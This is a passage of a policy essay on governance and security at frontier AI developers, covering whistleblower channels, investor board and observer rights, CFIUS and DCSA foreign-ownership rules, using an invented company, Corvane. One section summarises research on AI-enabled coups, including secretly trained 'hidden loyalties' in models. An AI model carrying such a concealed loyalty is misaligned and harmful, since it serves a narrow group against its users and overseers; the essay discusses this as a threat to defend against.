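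Hotlines let staff report concerns without going through their managers. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns later that year. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised a way to report breaches anonymously, and a route to the board for reports about the official in charge of the policy. But if reports stay inside the company, the company is still judging itself, and if only four people knew about an exception, the executive can guess who reported it.

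A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further. Large frontier developers must give safety staff an anonymous reporting channel and send the reports to officers and directors every quarter, but not to any officer or director accused in them. The law also protects safety staff who go to the state's attorney general about catastrophic risks. A complaint that the chief executive let a foreign partner skip a security review might not qualify for this protection.

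Outside auditors such as METR can examine things a board committee can't, and the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give such auditors employee-like access. But auditors rely on insiders who feel free to answer their questions, and if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI staff now have a reason to tell them less.

### Leaders with control of advanced AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much larger danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. Seizing a country has required soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and coups often fail because enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group that controlled those systems would no longer need their cooperation.

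The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI that obeys them personally. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that other people, including the armed forces, later rely on. A few people could keep exclusive access to a model far better than any other at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The paper covers heads of state and military commanders as well as company executives.

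Much of the argument depends on whether AI will be able to replace the people whose refusal now matters, including soldiers and police, and whether one group will get far enough ahead. Nobody knows either yet. While several companies have models of similar strength, each is some check on the others. But hidden loyalties do not depend on a large lead, and an executive who can waive a security review today could waive the review that would have found one.

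Government vetting would make this only a little less likely. The adjudicative guidelines cover people who have supported overthrowing the government by force or other unconstitutional means, so an investigator might stop someone who had already talked about it. No guideline covers wanting too much power, and it's hard to see how officials could judge that fairly in founders, most of whom are unusually ambitious. Vetting would help more against a founder who secretly worked for a foreign state, because investigators look for that.

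Requiring executives to hold security clearances could also make it easier for a president to misuse a company's AI. The president would need the company's leaders to cooperate, or at least not to object. If those leaders needed a clearance to keep their jobs, the president's own officials would decide who could hold them. Over time the government would tend to approve people it found easy to work with, and the leaders most likely to refuse an unlawful request might already have lost their posts.

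Davidson and colleagues recommend that outside experts test models for hidden loyalties, that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and that more than one institution have access to the strongest systems. These measures do not depend on judging anyone's character. Requiring several people to approve any use of a model without its safeguards would constrain both a founder and an official pressuring the founder.

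## Investors with board seats, observer seats and information rights

A chief executive may relax a security control to please someone outside the company. For example, the partner's data centre that Corvane's security team wanted three weeks to inspect could belong to an investor who is deciding whether to join the next funding round. Such an investor rarely controls the company. It holds smaller rights, perhaps a seat at board meetings or a promise that the company will consult it first, and these largely determine what it learns and how much pressure it can apply. The US government can review some of these rights when the investor is foreign, but it usually reviews an American investor's rights only under competition law.

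### What investors can get without control

An investor who appoints one of Corvane's nine directors gets one vote and sees whatever the board sees, including security audits, release dates and negotiating limits. The director can also question the head of security in front of the other directors. But directors owe legal duties to Corvane itself, and a director who passed its secrets to a rival could face a lawsuit.

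An observer has no vote but usually receives the same papers as directors. On a board that rarely splits, lacking a vote matters little, because directors mostly exert influence by asking questions and signaling what they would find hard to support. Observers also owe the company less than directors do. Their duties come from a contract, which normally requires confidentiality but lets them report to the investor who sent them. In a 2019 case about Tibet Pharmaceuticals, a federal appeals court held that the role of two observers was not similar to a director's, partly because their loyalty was to the firm that had placed them.

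The contract usually lets the company send an observer out of the room or hold back papers, for example to protect legal advice or trade secrets. Corvane can therefore show its observer the accounts and withhold the security audit. Whether it does depends on how willing the chief executive is to offend the investor.

Some investor rights don't involve attending meetings. An investor may receive regular accounts, or technical information such as an unreleased model's test results and the chips it will need. An investor with a right to be consulted gets advance notice of a decision and time to object. Most minority investors also have a few narrow vetoes, such as over new shares that would rank above their own, which mainly protect their money. A veto over something the company badly needs to do is more valuable, because the investor can ask for a favour in return for its consent.

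### How CFIUS treats these rights

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. It can attach conditions to a deal or ask the president to block it. For most of its history it could act only if the foreign investor gained control of a US business.

Control does not require a majority of the shares. In one example in the eCFR text, a foreign company with nine per cent of the shares controls a US business because it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. In another, a foreign company with 13 per cent of the shares, one of seven board seats and only the standard protections for minority shareholders does not have control.

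Since February 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review investments like the second one, if the business falls into a covered category. Under the definition reproduced in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, the investment must give the foreign investor at least one of three things: access to important technical information that isn't public; a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate a director; or a part, other than by voting shares, in significant decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. The committee's rules count a right to be consulted as taking part.

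The table applies these rules to a foreign investor with a small stake in a covered business.

| What the investor holds | What it can see | What it can influence | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | All board papers and discussion | One vote, and the discussion | Yes |
| Observer seat | Usually the same papers | The discussion | Yes |
| Technical information | Designs, methods, test results | Nothing directly | Yes, if it concerns critical technology or infrastructure |
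| Right to be consulted | Plans before the company settles them | Timing and terms | Yes, if the decisions are of a listed kind |
| Regular accounts | Revenue, spending, cash | The price of the next deal | No |
| Veto | Whatever it needs to give consent | The decision it can block | Narrow protections, no; broad vetoes may amount to control |
| Shares with no other rights | What other shareholders see | Votes, if the shares carry any | No |

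Investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand who meet certain criteria are exempt from the rules on non-controlling investments, but not from the rules on control. An exception for investment funds matters more to AI companies, because much foreign money reaches them through American venture firms. eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* sets the conditions. Only a manager who is not a foreign person may run the fund. The foreign investor may sit on the fund's advisory committee, but neither the investor nor the committee may control the manager's decisions, and the investor may not have the power to appoint or dismiss the manager, or set the manager's pay, on its own. The investor also may not receive technical information through the committee or get any of the three kinds of right in the company itself.

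Suppose an Abu Dhabi fund puts $500 million into an American venture fund that owns eight per cent of the AI company Corvane. An American partner at the venture firm sits on Corvane's board, and someone from Abu Dhabi sits on the venture fund's advisory committee. CFIUS has no role as long as the partner keeps Corvane's technical information from the advisory committee, but nobody outside the firm is likely to check that.

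Parties to most deals can choose whether to notify CFIUS, but it can review a deal they didn't report, even years later. They must file if a business with critical technologies would need an export licence to share them with the investor, or if the investor gets at least a quarter of the votes in a covered business and a foreign state owns 49 per cent or more of the investor. A state fund that buys two per cent of an AI developer would fall well below that voting threshold. The eCFR text exempts some deals from mandatory filing, including investments held through an entity that already operates under a security agreement with the government because of its foreign owners.

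### Whether a frontier AI developer is a covered business

The 2020 rule, as published in the Federal Register, covers businesses related to critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. None of these categories explicitly includes AI models, so whether the rule covers an AI developer depends on what else the developer does.

The data category is probably the easiest to meet. It includes businesses that hold certain kinds of identifiable information, such as details of health or financial difficulties, on more than a million people. Users of consumer chatbots share both kinds of information. OpenAI, with over a billion weekly users, very likely qualifies, as do its main rivals. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so no published decision confirms this.

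Whether a company has critical technologies depends mostly on export control lists. Advanced AI chips are on those lists, so a developer that designs its own chips, as OpenAI does with Broadcom, should count as having critical technologies. FindLaw's text gives the example of a parent company that becomes a covered business because its subsidiary makes a critical technology. The status of model weights is less certain. The Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its list in January 2025, then announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. Its June 2026 restriction on two Anthropic models probably did not make them critical technologies, because it applied to one company and lasted 18 days.

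A foreign investor's access to technical information gives CFIUS the power to review an investment only if the information concerns critical technology or infrastructure. If Corvane is a covered business solely because of its users' data, CFIUS can review the investor's observer seat but may have no power over a contract that sends the same investor Corvane's training methods every month. Adding the weights of the most capable models to the definition of critical technologies would close this gap without requiring CFIUS to examine more passive shareholders.

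### Microsoft and Apple at OpenAI

CFIUS cannot review the investors with the closest access to frontier developers, because they are American. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. When Altman returned, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on its board.

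Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, writing that it had confidence in the new board and no longer needed the role. Scrutiny from competition regulators was another likely reason. The British authority had been seeking views on the partnership since December 2023, and the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun looking at it in January 2024.

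Bloomberg had reported earlier that month that Apple would get an observer seat too, and that Phil Schiller, who runs its App Store, would take it. Apple had no shares in OpenAI. The seat came with an agreement to put ChatGPT on iPhones, so a distribution agreement can bring the same access to a board as an investment of billions of dollars. Apple never took the seat, and OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors.

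Losing the observer seat made little difference to Microsoft. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI and had rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Those rights let Microsoft use new models that an observer might only hear were coming. Anyone vetting the people at Microsoft who could do most damage to OpenAI's security would have started with the engineers who handle those models, and with their managers.

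### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon and Google own much of Anthropic but have no seats on its board. Google owned about 14 per cent, with no voting control, board seat or observer, according to court papers that became public in early 2025, as described by Allocations, which sells services to investment funds. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent and Google 13.4 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted all of them, but a contract caps conversion, and Amazon chose not to waive the cap.

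All these shares are Class N, which carries no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of Class N as primarily "strategic business partners". The shares generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so such a buyer of Google's stake would generally gain voting rights that Google does not have.

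Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon give them more than their shares do. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces. Anthropic told investors that these sales give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that the companies might put their own computing needs first. All three also sell AI models that compete with Claude.

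The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the best evidence of what cloud investors learn. This staff study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using internal documents up to September 2024 that the commission compelled the companies to provide. Staff found that the cloud companies had consultation, control and exclusivity rights to varying degrees, in some cases including board seats. The partners could also place engineers in each other's companies.

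The information that reached the investors included development methods, plans for new chips, customers' usage and revenue. One cloud company called this information a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", according to the FTC summary of the study. Another document describes the partnership's appeal as a chance to learn the "art" of refining models while the cloud company's own were still immature. Much of the material that the cloud companies received under contract would also be useful to a spy.

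Commission staff combined or anonymised the study's findings to protect trade secrets, so a reader can't tell which company had which right. Ferguson (2025), whom President Trump made the commission's chair days later, stressed in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the work was narrow and quick. Staff looked at competition rather than espionage, and did not examine whether the cloud companies protected what they learned or whether anyone had vetted the employees who received it.

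### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's listing made it almost impossible for an outside investor to choose a director without the founders' agreement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and a general vote elects the other three. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and all the ordinary shares together have the other 49.9 per cent. Before the listing, a large investor could negotiate a board seat in return for leading a funding round. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, joined the board in 2023 after Spark led one.

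Ordinary investors also receive less private information from a listed company, which must generally publish important news to everyone at once. Start-up investors usually have an agreement that gives them regular accounts, but in the standard version that right ends when the company lists. Anthropic has an investors' rights agreement, one of the 33 contracts and other documents described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The listing did not end the commercial contracts through which suppliers learn about chips, demand and prices.

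Suppliers also bought more shares. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC together paid $26 billion for non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The TSMC purchase is the clearest case for CFIUS because the buyer is foreign, but CFIUS rules would not cover shares that come without a board seat, technical information or a part in decisions. Nor would they cover a foreign state fund that bought ordinary shares on the exchange, even though those shares carry a vote.

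The listing replaced $12.5 billion of Anthropic's conditional funding with cash. Google had agreed to provide up to $30 billion, which it could tie to revenue targets. Another $20 billion was available before the listing, and Google's $10 billion purchase counted towards it. AMD had promised up to $5 billion as its chips arrived, and paid half of that at once.

Broadcom's financing of Anthropic shows how much power a supplier can have without a board seat or a vote. Broadcom has committed up to $42 billion in notes that Anthropic can use only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment. The notes carry nine per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

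### Gulf and other sovereign investors

MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company, is probably the investor that worries people most. Its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and its founding partners are Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign funds, and the AI group G42 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*). Sheikh Tahnoon is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. He is therefore responsible for both MGX's commercial interests and the state's, which makes it hard for American officials to separate the two.

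MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In March 2026 it co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, which valued the company at $852 billion (Semafor, *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit*, 2026). By June it had raised nearly $50 billion more from outside investors and was putting that money into OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centres (Dina, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, 2026). Because MGX manages this fund itself, the exception for American-run funds would not cover it, even for the part from American investors. In October MGX was discussing having a group of UAE funds supply up to $10 billion of a further $30 billion for OpenAI.

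Several other states have invested too. Singapore's sovereign fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and the Qatar Investment Authority had invested in the company's previous round. Qatar's fund and MGX both invested in xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026. Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI the following month, shortly after SpaceX agreed to buy xAI. Whether any of these investors has an observer or a right to technical information matters more for security than how much they invested, but it is not public.

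Anthropic has changed its position on Gulf investment. In March 2024, when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, even though the shares carried no voting rights. A unit of Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought the largest part. In July 2025, WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment after all. He wanted the investment to be purely financial and accepted that it would enrich authoritarian rulers.

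### Should the government control the seat or the person in it?

An investor can usually replace its observer whenever it likes, so officials could spend six months checking Corvane's observer, find nothing, and see the investor send someone else the next month. Vetting the observer also doesn't control what the investor does with the information, since even an honest observer's job is to report back. Limiting the investor's observer right applies to whoever holds the seat. Corvane could give its observer the accounts but no security papers, or refuse to have an observer and hold a quarterly call with the investor instead.

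CFIUS usually imposes conditions that restrict what a foreign investor may see or do. Officials also look at some individuals, because a full notice must include the CVs and identity details of the investor's own directors and senior officers. When G42 bought into Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, the two companies notified CFIUS. They then changed the deal so that G42 would get only non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS no longer had anything to review. The concern continued, and Semafor reported that Cerebras's listing was delayed because US regulators had flagged its ties to G42 as a possible security risk. Cerebras eventually listed in May 2026.

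G42 was also Cerebras's largest customer, which may explain why giving up votes didn't settle the matter. Restrictions on an investor work only if they cover every way it gets information and influence, including supply contracts.

Checking the person makes more sense for a director than for an observer. A director has a vote, may stay for ten years, and needs papers that the company cannot easily withhold. Checking the person also helps when the risk has nothing to do with the investor. If an American venture partner on Corvane's board secretly owed money to a foreign intelligence officer, CFIUS would not notice, because there would be no foreign investment to review. Even if Corvane held a facility clearance, it could probably have the partner excluded rather than investigated.

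### The next cheque

There is a good argument against vetting investors who take no governance rights. They see no board papers, cast no votes on security and make money only if the company prospers, so a theft of its model weights would hurt them too. Frontier models cost so much to train that a developer that refused their money might fall behind one that accepted it, possibly one in China. US law largely reflects this reasoning, since the CFIUS rules exclude purely passive stakes.

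Critics object that an investor with no rights can still influence a company, because the chief executive knows the investor can decide whether to join the next funding round. Amodei conceded in his memo that the prospect of future investment gives a funder some soft power and makes its other requests harder to resist. His answer was to take the money and refuse any other requests.

The size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to this kind of influence. If OpenAI raised $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money, $10 billion from the UAE would buy only about 0.7 per cent of the company but make up a third of the round. An investor with a 15 per cent stake and no intention of adding to it may have less influence over a chief executive than one who has promised a third of the money the company soon needs.

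A funder has more influence if it also supplies something else. OpenAI chose Abu Dhabi for its first Stargate data centre outside the United States, and a G42 subsidiary is building it. Altman planned to visit in June 2026 and meet executives from MGX, Mubadala, G42 and the state oil company, but he called off the trip. If Abu Dhabi asked for OpenAI's newest models to run in that data centre, Altman would have to consider how a refusal would affect the building, the next investment and a major customer, even if nobody threatened him.

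There is no public evidence that a Gulf fund has changed a frontier company's security policy in this way. The terms of OpenAI's October offer suggest that the company was in the stronger bargaining position, because it set its own price and had not chosen a lead investor, who would normally negotiate one. A company depends much less on a funder when others are ready to replace it. This dependence would be a greater concern if few investors wanted AI shares, and a government that waited until then to set limits would be imposing them on companies short of money.

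Companies can reduce the dependence themselves. Corvane's board could cap the share of any round that comes from funds tied to one foreign state, and require that different people negotiate the investment and the data centre. It could also require the independent directors' approval for any deal that links the two. Such rules would help an honest chief executive, who could tell a minister that the decision was not hers to make.

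Having plenty of cash helps even more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash before its listing at $131 billion, and Zinner puts the proceeds it will keep at about $117 billion. Of its roughly $900 billion in commitments, about $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic could therefore turn down any single investor for at least a year, though turning down Google or Amazon would be far harder because it runs on their computers. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027 at the earliest, and until then it has to raise its largest sums from the few investors that can afford them, several of which belong to Gulf states.

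## Government-approved directors in companies with foreign owners

A company with a foreign investor can still do classified work for the US government, but it may have to put government-approved directors on its board. Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, counted nearly 400 such companies in 2015, including the American operations of the British manufacturers BAE and Rolls-Royce. He had to rely on interviews, archives and freedom-of-information requests because the government does not publish the names of the companies or the directors.

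### What counts as foreign influence

Section 2004.34 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a US company as under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The power may come from shares, a contract or a say in choosing directors, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it.

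Companies report their foreign ties on the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, which the invented AI company Corvane had to submit to get its clearance. Verstein gives the 2018 thresholds. Foreign ownership of five per cent of the shares, or ten per cent of the votes, was important but not decisive. A company also had to report any foreign customer that provided more than five per cent of its revenue or net income, and had to report its foreign income if all foreign sources together provided more than 30 per cent. If Corvane had revenue of $10 billion, it would have to report a $600 million contract with one foreign ministry. A developer whose chatbot is popular abroad could pass 30 per cent through ordinary subscriptions.

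Besides the size of the foreign stake, DCSA considers any record of espionage or unauthorised technology transfer, the sensitivity of the classified work, and whether a foreign government owns part of the company. According to Verstein, officials are likely to assume the worst if a company can't find out who is behind a fund that holds its shares. A company under FOCI cannot get a clearance until it agrees to measures that deal with the problem. One that already has a clearance may keep it while it negotiates, provided classified information is not at risk.

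### From a board resolution to a voting trust

The table lists DCSA's five standard arrangements for foreign ownership, from mildest to most severe, following section 2004.34 and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Arrangement | When DCSA uses it | Who sits on the board | What the foreign owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a seat | The company's usual directors | Access to classified information, and any post that could affect classified work |
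| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a seat but does not control the company | The owner's representative and at least one outside director, alongside the others | Its representative's access to classified information |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Three outside directors, one or two cleared executives, and one or two representatives of the owner | A majority on the board, and access to classified information |
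| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Three proxy holders and any directors they elect | Nearly all its voting rights, though it keeps legal title to the shares |
| Voting trust | The owner effectively controls the company | Three trustees and any directors they elect | The same voting rights, and legal title |

In DCSA's example of when a company would use a board resolution, a British national owns ten per cent of the voting stock but cannot appoint a director. In the resolution, the board names the foreign shareholders, states how much they own, and makes much the same promises about them as Corvane's board made about its uncleared directors in its exclusion resolution. If a Danish corporation owned 25 per cent and could appoint a director, DCSA would want a security control agreement.

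A foreign owner with control may prefer a special security agreement because it lets the owner keep a say in the business. But before the company can receive Top Secret information, or certain other material such as communications security and nuclear weapons data, the government must determine that access is consistent with the national interest. For some categories, a second agency must agree.

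A proxy agreement or voting trust avoids that step because it leaves the owner so little power. Three American citizens vote the owner's shares and oversee the company without the owner's instructions. The owner must still approve a sale of most of the assets, a pledge of the shares, a merger, a dissolution or a bankruptcy filing. The company must also be able to survive without the owner's support. Voting trusts have almost disappeared, partly because the tax reasons for choosing them no longer apply.

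The foreign owner nominates the first outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, but DCSA must approve them. Each needs a clearance as high as the company's. Proxy holders later choose their own successors. Under the template Verstein examined, the owner could veto only three candidates. Agreements expire after five years. In 2015, 76 companies had proxy holders, and government-approved members held a majority on nearly nine in ten of the boards Verstein counted.

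### The outside director's two loyalties

An outside director must be a US citizen living in the United States, with no earlier involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. Officials also consider whether the nominee sits on too many other boards. *Qualifications for Outside Directors/Proxy Holders/Trustees*, a page from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, includes a questionnaire for nominees. The government checks an outside director's independence as well as their loyalty, whereas the clearance process for an ordinary chief executive covers only loyalty and reliability.

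The outside directors and the cleared executives on the board form a government security committee. It oversees classified and export-controlled matters and the plans that govern emails, phone calls and video meetings with the owner. It also decides how much notice the owner's staff must give before routine visits. The facility security officer advises the committee and attends its meetings, so the officer can reach these board members without going through the chief executive. An American-owned contractor doesn't have to provide that access. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year.

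Directors of an American company normally owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Brower and Capito (2025), in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, explain that outside directors must put what they believe to be the interest of national security ahead of the interests of the company and its shareholders. The government's template is written to override state law on this point. Verstein writes that, in theory, a director would have to accept an outrageous cost to the company for a trivial gain in security. One director told him that a $2 billion company had spent $30 million to make sure an unclassified contract did not undermine its classified ones. A senior official responded that breaking the rules would have cost the company the whole $2 billion.

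An owner who thinks an outside director is doing a bad job can do little about it, because DCSA must approve any removal. A former senior DCSA official told Verstein that they knew of no removals in their five years there. Brower and Capito, who advise companies on these agreements, warn that a director who objects to leaving may complain to the government that the owner is trying to take improper control. These obstacles protect honest directors from pressure, but they also make it hard to replace useless ones. People in the industry told Verstein about a retired senior officer on one of these boards who did not know how to use a laptop.

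Investors tend to pay less for a company if they must give up control of it. In 1992 Thomson-CSF, a defence company mostly owned by the French state, agreed to pay $450 million for the missile division of LTV, a bankrupt American conglomerate. It expected a special security agreement, which would have given it a few board seats, but the Pentagon pushed for a proxy agreement, which would have given it none. Thomson withdrew because it wanted a say over the chief executive's pay and the budget, and the next offer was $385 million. Verstein treats the $65 million difference as a cost of the stricter terms, though he concedes that a buyer planning to pass on missile secrets might also have bid high.

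The rule against earlier involvement makes it harder to find directors who understand the business. During the Second World War the US government seized the chemical company General Dyestuff. It removed most of the board, including the company's president, Ernst Halbach, whom it considered a front for the enemy. The new managers could not run the company, so officials brought Halbach back as a consultant. A frontier AI company could face a similar shortage. Its own former researchers could not be outside directors, and many others who understand the work are at rival companies.

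### The 1996 review

The most detailed public evidence on whether these directors do their job is thirty years old. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 14 foreign-owned or partly foreign-owned defence contractors between 1992 and 1995. It chose them partly for the sensitivity of their work, so its findings cannot be extended to the other companies with such agreements. It did not try to determine whether any secrets had leaked.

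GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) reports that the approved directors at most of the 14 companies did little to check that the agreements were working. They seemed actively involved in both management and security at only two. A typical director attended four meetings a year, and annual pay ranged from $1,500 to $75,000. At one proxy company, the board had not met in person for four years, and the foreign parent had selected the chief executive. When officials suggested that directors at two companies monitor more closely, some refused, saying they had held important positions and that such detailed oversight was not their role.

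GAO found apparent conflicts of interest at four companies. One proxy holder had hidden an earlier role in a joint venture with the foreign owners. He was also the company's part-time chief executive, a job that paid about $272,000 a year for roughly eight days' work a month, while a proxy holder's stipend was $50,000. Officials concluded that he was ineligible to be a proxy holder, but he remained one.

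Some foreign owners kept more power than they should have had. One rejected a proxy company's strategic plan and said it would keep objecting until the plan included closer collaboration with itself. Another, under a special security agreement, replaced two presidents of its American company one after the other. The first said he had lost his job for trying to enforce the agreement. The owner blamed poor business results, and the outside directors agreed.

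GAO recommended that the approved directors control the security officer's appointment, pay and dismissal. It also wanted the Pentagon to be able to make directors resign if they neglected their security duties. The Pentagon preferred to educate and encourage directors, an approach GAO said some had already rejected. GAO reviewed the subject again in 2005 and concluded that the Pentagon could not ensure its oversight was sufficient.

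Inspection results since then are mixed. Verstein found that 19 per cent of companies with these agreements earned a "commendable" rating in 2014, while 17 per cent of all cleared facilities had done so in 2012. But in a 2011 Pentagon report, 1.7 per cent of companies under foreign influence had the lowest ratings, compared with 0.7 per cent of other companies. Companies with agreements also receive closer government attention, so it is hard to tell how much the directors contribute.

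### TikTok's American board

Security concerns can shape a company's board even outside the clearance system, as with the video app TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control, because of fears about Americans' data and Chinese influence over what they watch. In September 2025 the White House said that Americans with national security and cybersecurity credentials would hold six of the seven board seats at a new US company, according to Bloomberg's *TikTok Deal Gives Americans 6 of 7 Board Seats, Leavitt Says* (2025).

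The new company started work on 22 January 2026. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, a press release from one of the investors, lists the directors:

| Director | Position when appointed |
|---|---|
| Shou Chew | Chief executive of TikTok worldwide |
| Timothy Dattels | Senior adviser at the investment firm TPG |
| Mark Dooley | Managing director at Susquehanna, a trading firm whose affiliate is an investor |
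| Egon Durban | Co-chief executive of the investor Silver Lake |
| Raul Fernandez | Chief executive of the IT company DXC; independent director and chair of the security committee |
| Kenneth Glueck | Executive vice-president at Oracle, an investor that also hosts the data and helps to check the code |
| David Scott | Chief strategy and safety officer at MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor; member of the security committee |

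No later change to the board seems to have been announced. The release describes the board only as majority-American and mentions security experience only for Fernandez and Scott. Five of the seven directors work for TikTok or for investors and their affiliates, so they could not be outside directors at a cleared company. MGX's representative would also be ineligible for a government security committee, which excludes a foreign owner's representatives. The comparison is a little unfair to the venture, because the government was worried about ByteDance rather than Abu Dhabi.

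ByteDance remains the largest shareholder, with 19.9 per cent, but the Justice Department decided in July 2026 that a ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied to the new company. It reasoned that the app "functions independently of ByteDance" and is majority American-owned, according to MediaPost's *Federal Employees Can Download TikTok On Government Devices* (2026). The White House lifted the ban in August. Officials relied on the change of owners, and there is no public sign that they vetted individual directors.

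### A sovereign fund at Corvane

Suppose a foreign state's investment fund buys eight per cent of Corvane's voting shares while Corvane holds a Top Secret facility clearance. If the fund has no right to a board seat, a board resolution would probably be enough. DCSA would give weight to the fund's government ownership, but Corvane would not have to add anyone to its board. The same would probably apply to most sovereign investors in real frontier developers, unless they have board rights that are not public.

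If the fund negotiates a seat, the likely choice is a security control agreement. The fund's director and at least one outside director would join the existing nine, and the company would need a security committee. The agreement would not by itself limit Corvane to lower levels of classified work.

DCSA could require stricter terms if foreign investors have special rights, such as vetoes. At one company that GAO reviewed, four foreign investors together owned 49 per cent and each had a director on the board. Any one of those directors could block 16 kinds of decision, including the annual budget. DCSA's predecessor objected to mild terms, but the Pentagon's policy office overruled it and accepted a special arrangement without outside directors on the board. A fund that owned eight per cent of Corvane and could veto its budget would also raise the question of whether mild terms were enough.

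The fund might also supply electricity for a data centre or promise a third of the next funding round. Section 2004.34 allows DCSA to deal with influence that doesn't come from ownership. It can ask a company to change a contract, reduce its foreign income or show that it could survive without the foreign party. For Corvane this might help more than an extra director, because the promised funding could influence the chief executive more than the fund's one vote. But DCSA would have to connect the fund's influence to classified information or a classified contract.

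A security control agreement would protect the Pentagon's documents and help keep the fund from interfering with the Pentagon's project. It would also create records of the fund's visits and communications, which could help an investigator after a theft. But Corvane's model weights are unclassified, and so is most of what the fund's director would read in the board papers. The outside director could argue against storing weights in the fund's home country, since their duty is to national security, but they would have only one of eleven votes.

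GAO saw something similar happen to unclassified technology. At two companies with special security agreements, the foreign owners used export licences to obtain technology that the American managers did not want to share. One of those owners later competed against its company for a US Army contract using the company's own technology.

Moving the classified work to a subsidiary would widen the gap. Brower and Capito suggest this to foreign investors because it limits the restrictions to a small part of the business. If Corvane did this, the approved directors would sit on the board of the subsidiary, Corvane Federal, while the fund would keep its ordinary rights at the parent company, which controls the weights.

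Export controls could close part of the gap. Government security committees already oversee export-controlled technology, so if the Commerce Department put the most capable models' weights back on its control list, Corvane's committee would have to oversee foreign access to them, including the fund's. This would not help at a developer with only a board resolution, which has no such committee. Verstein suggests that the government might also place approved directors at purely American defence contractors. At a frontier developer, such directors would need an explicit duty to protect the weights and enough technical knowledge to notice when an executive was putting them at risk.

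## Trustees of nonprofit and mission-driven bodies

Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and of the OpenAI Foundation's board don't run the companies, but they choose company directors and can replace most of them. They are supposed to hold each company to its public mission, much as an outside director at a foreign-owned contractor must put national security ahead of the shareholders. Unlike those outside directors, they didn't need a security agency's approval.

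### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

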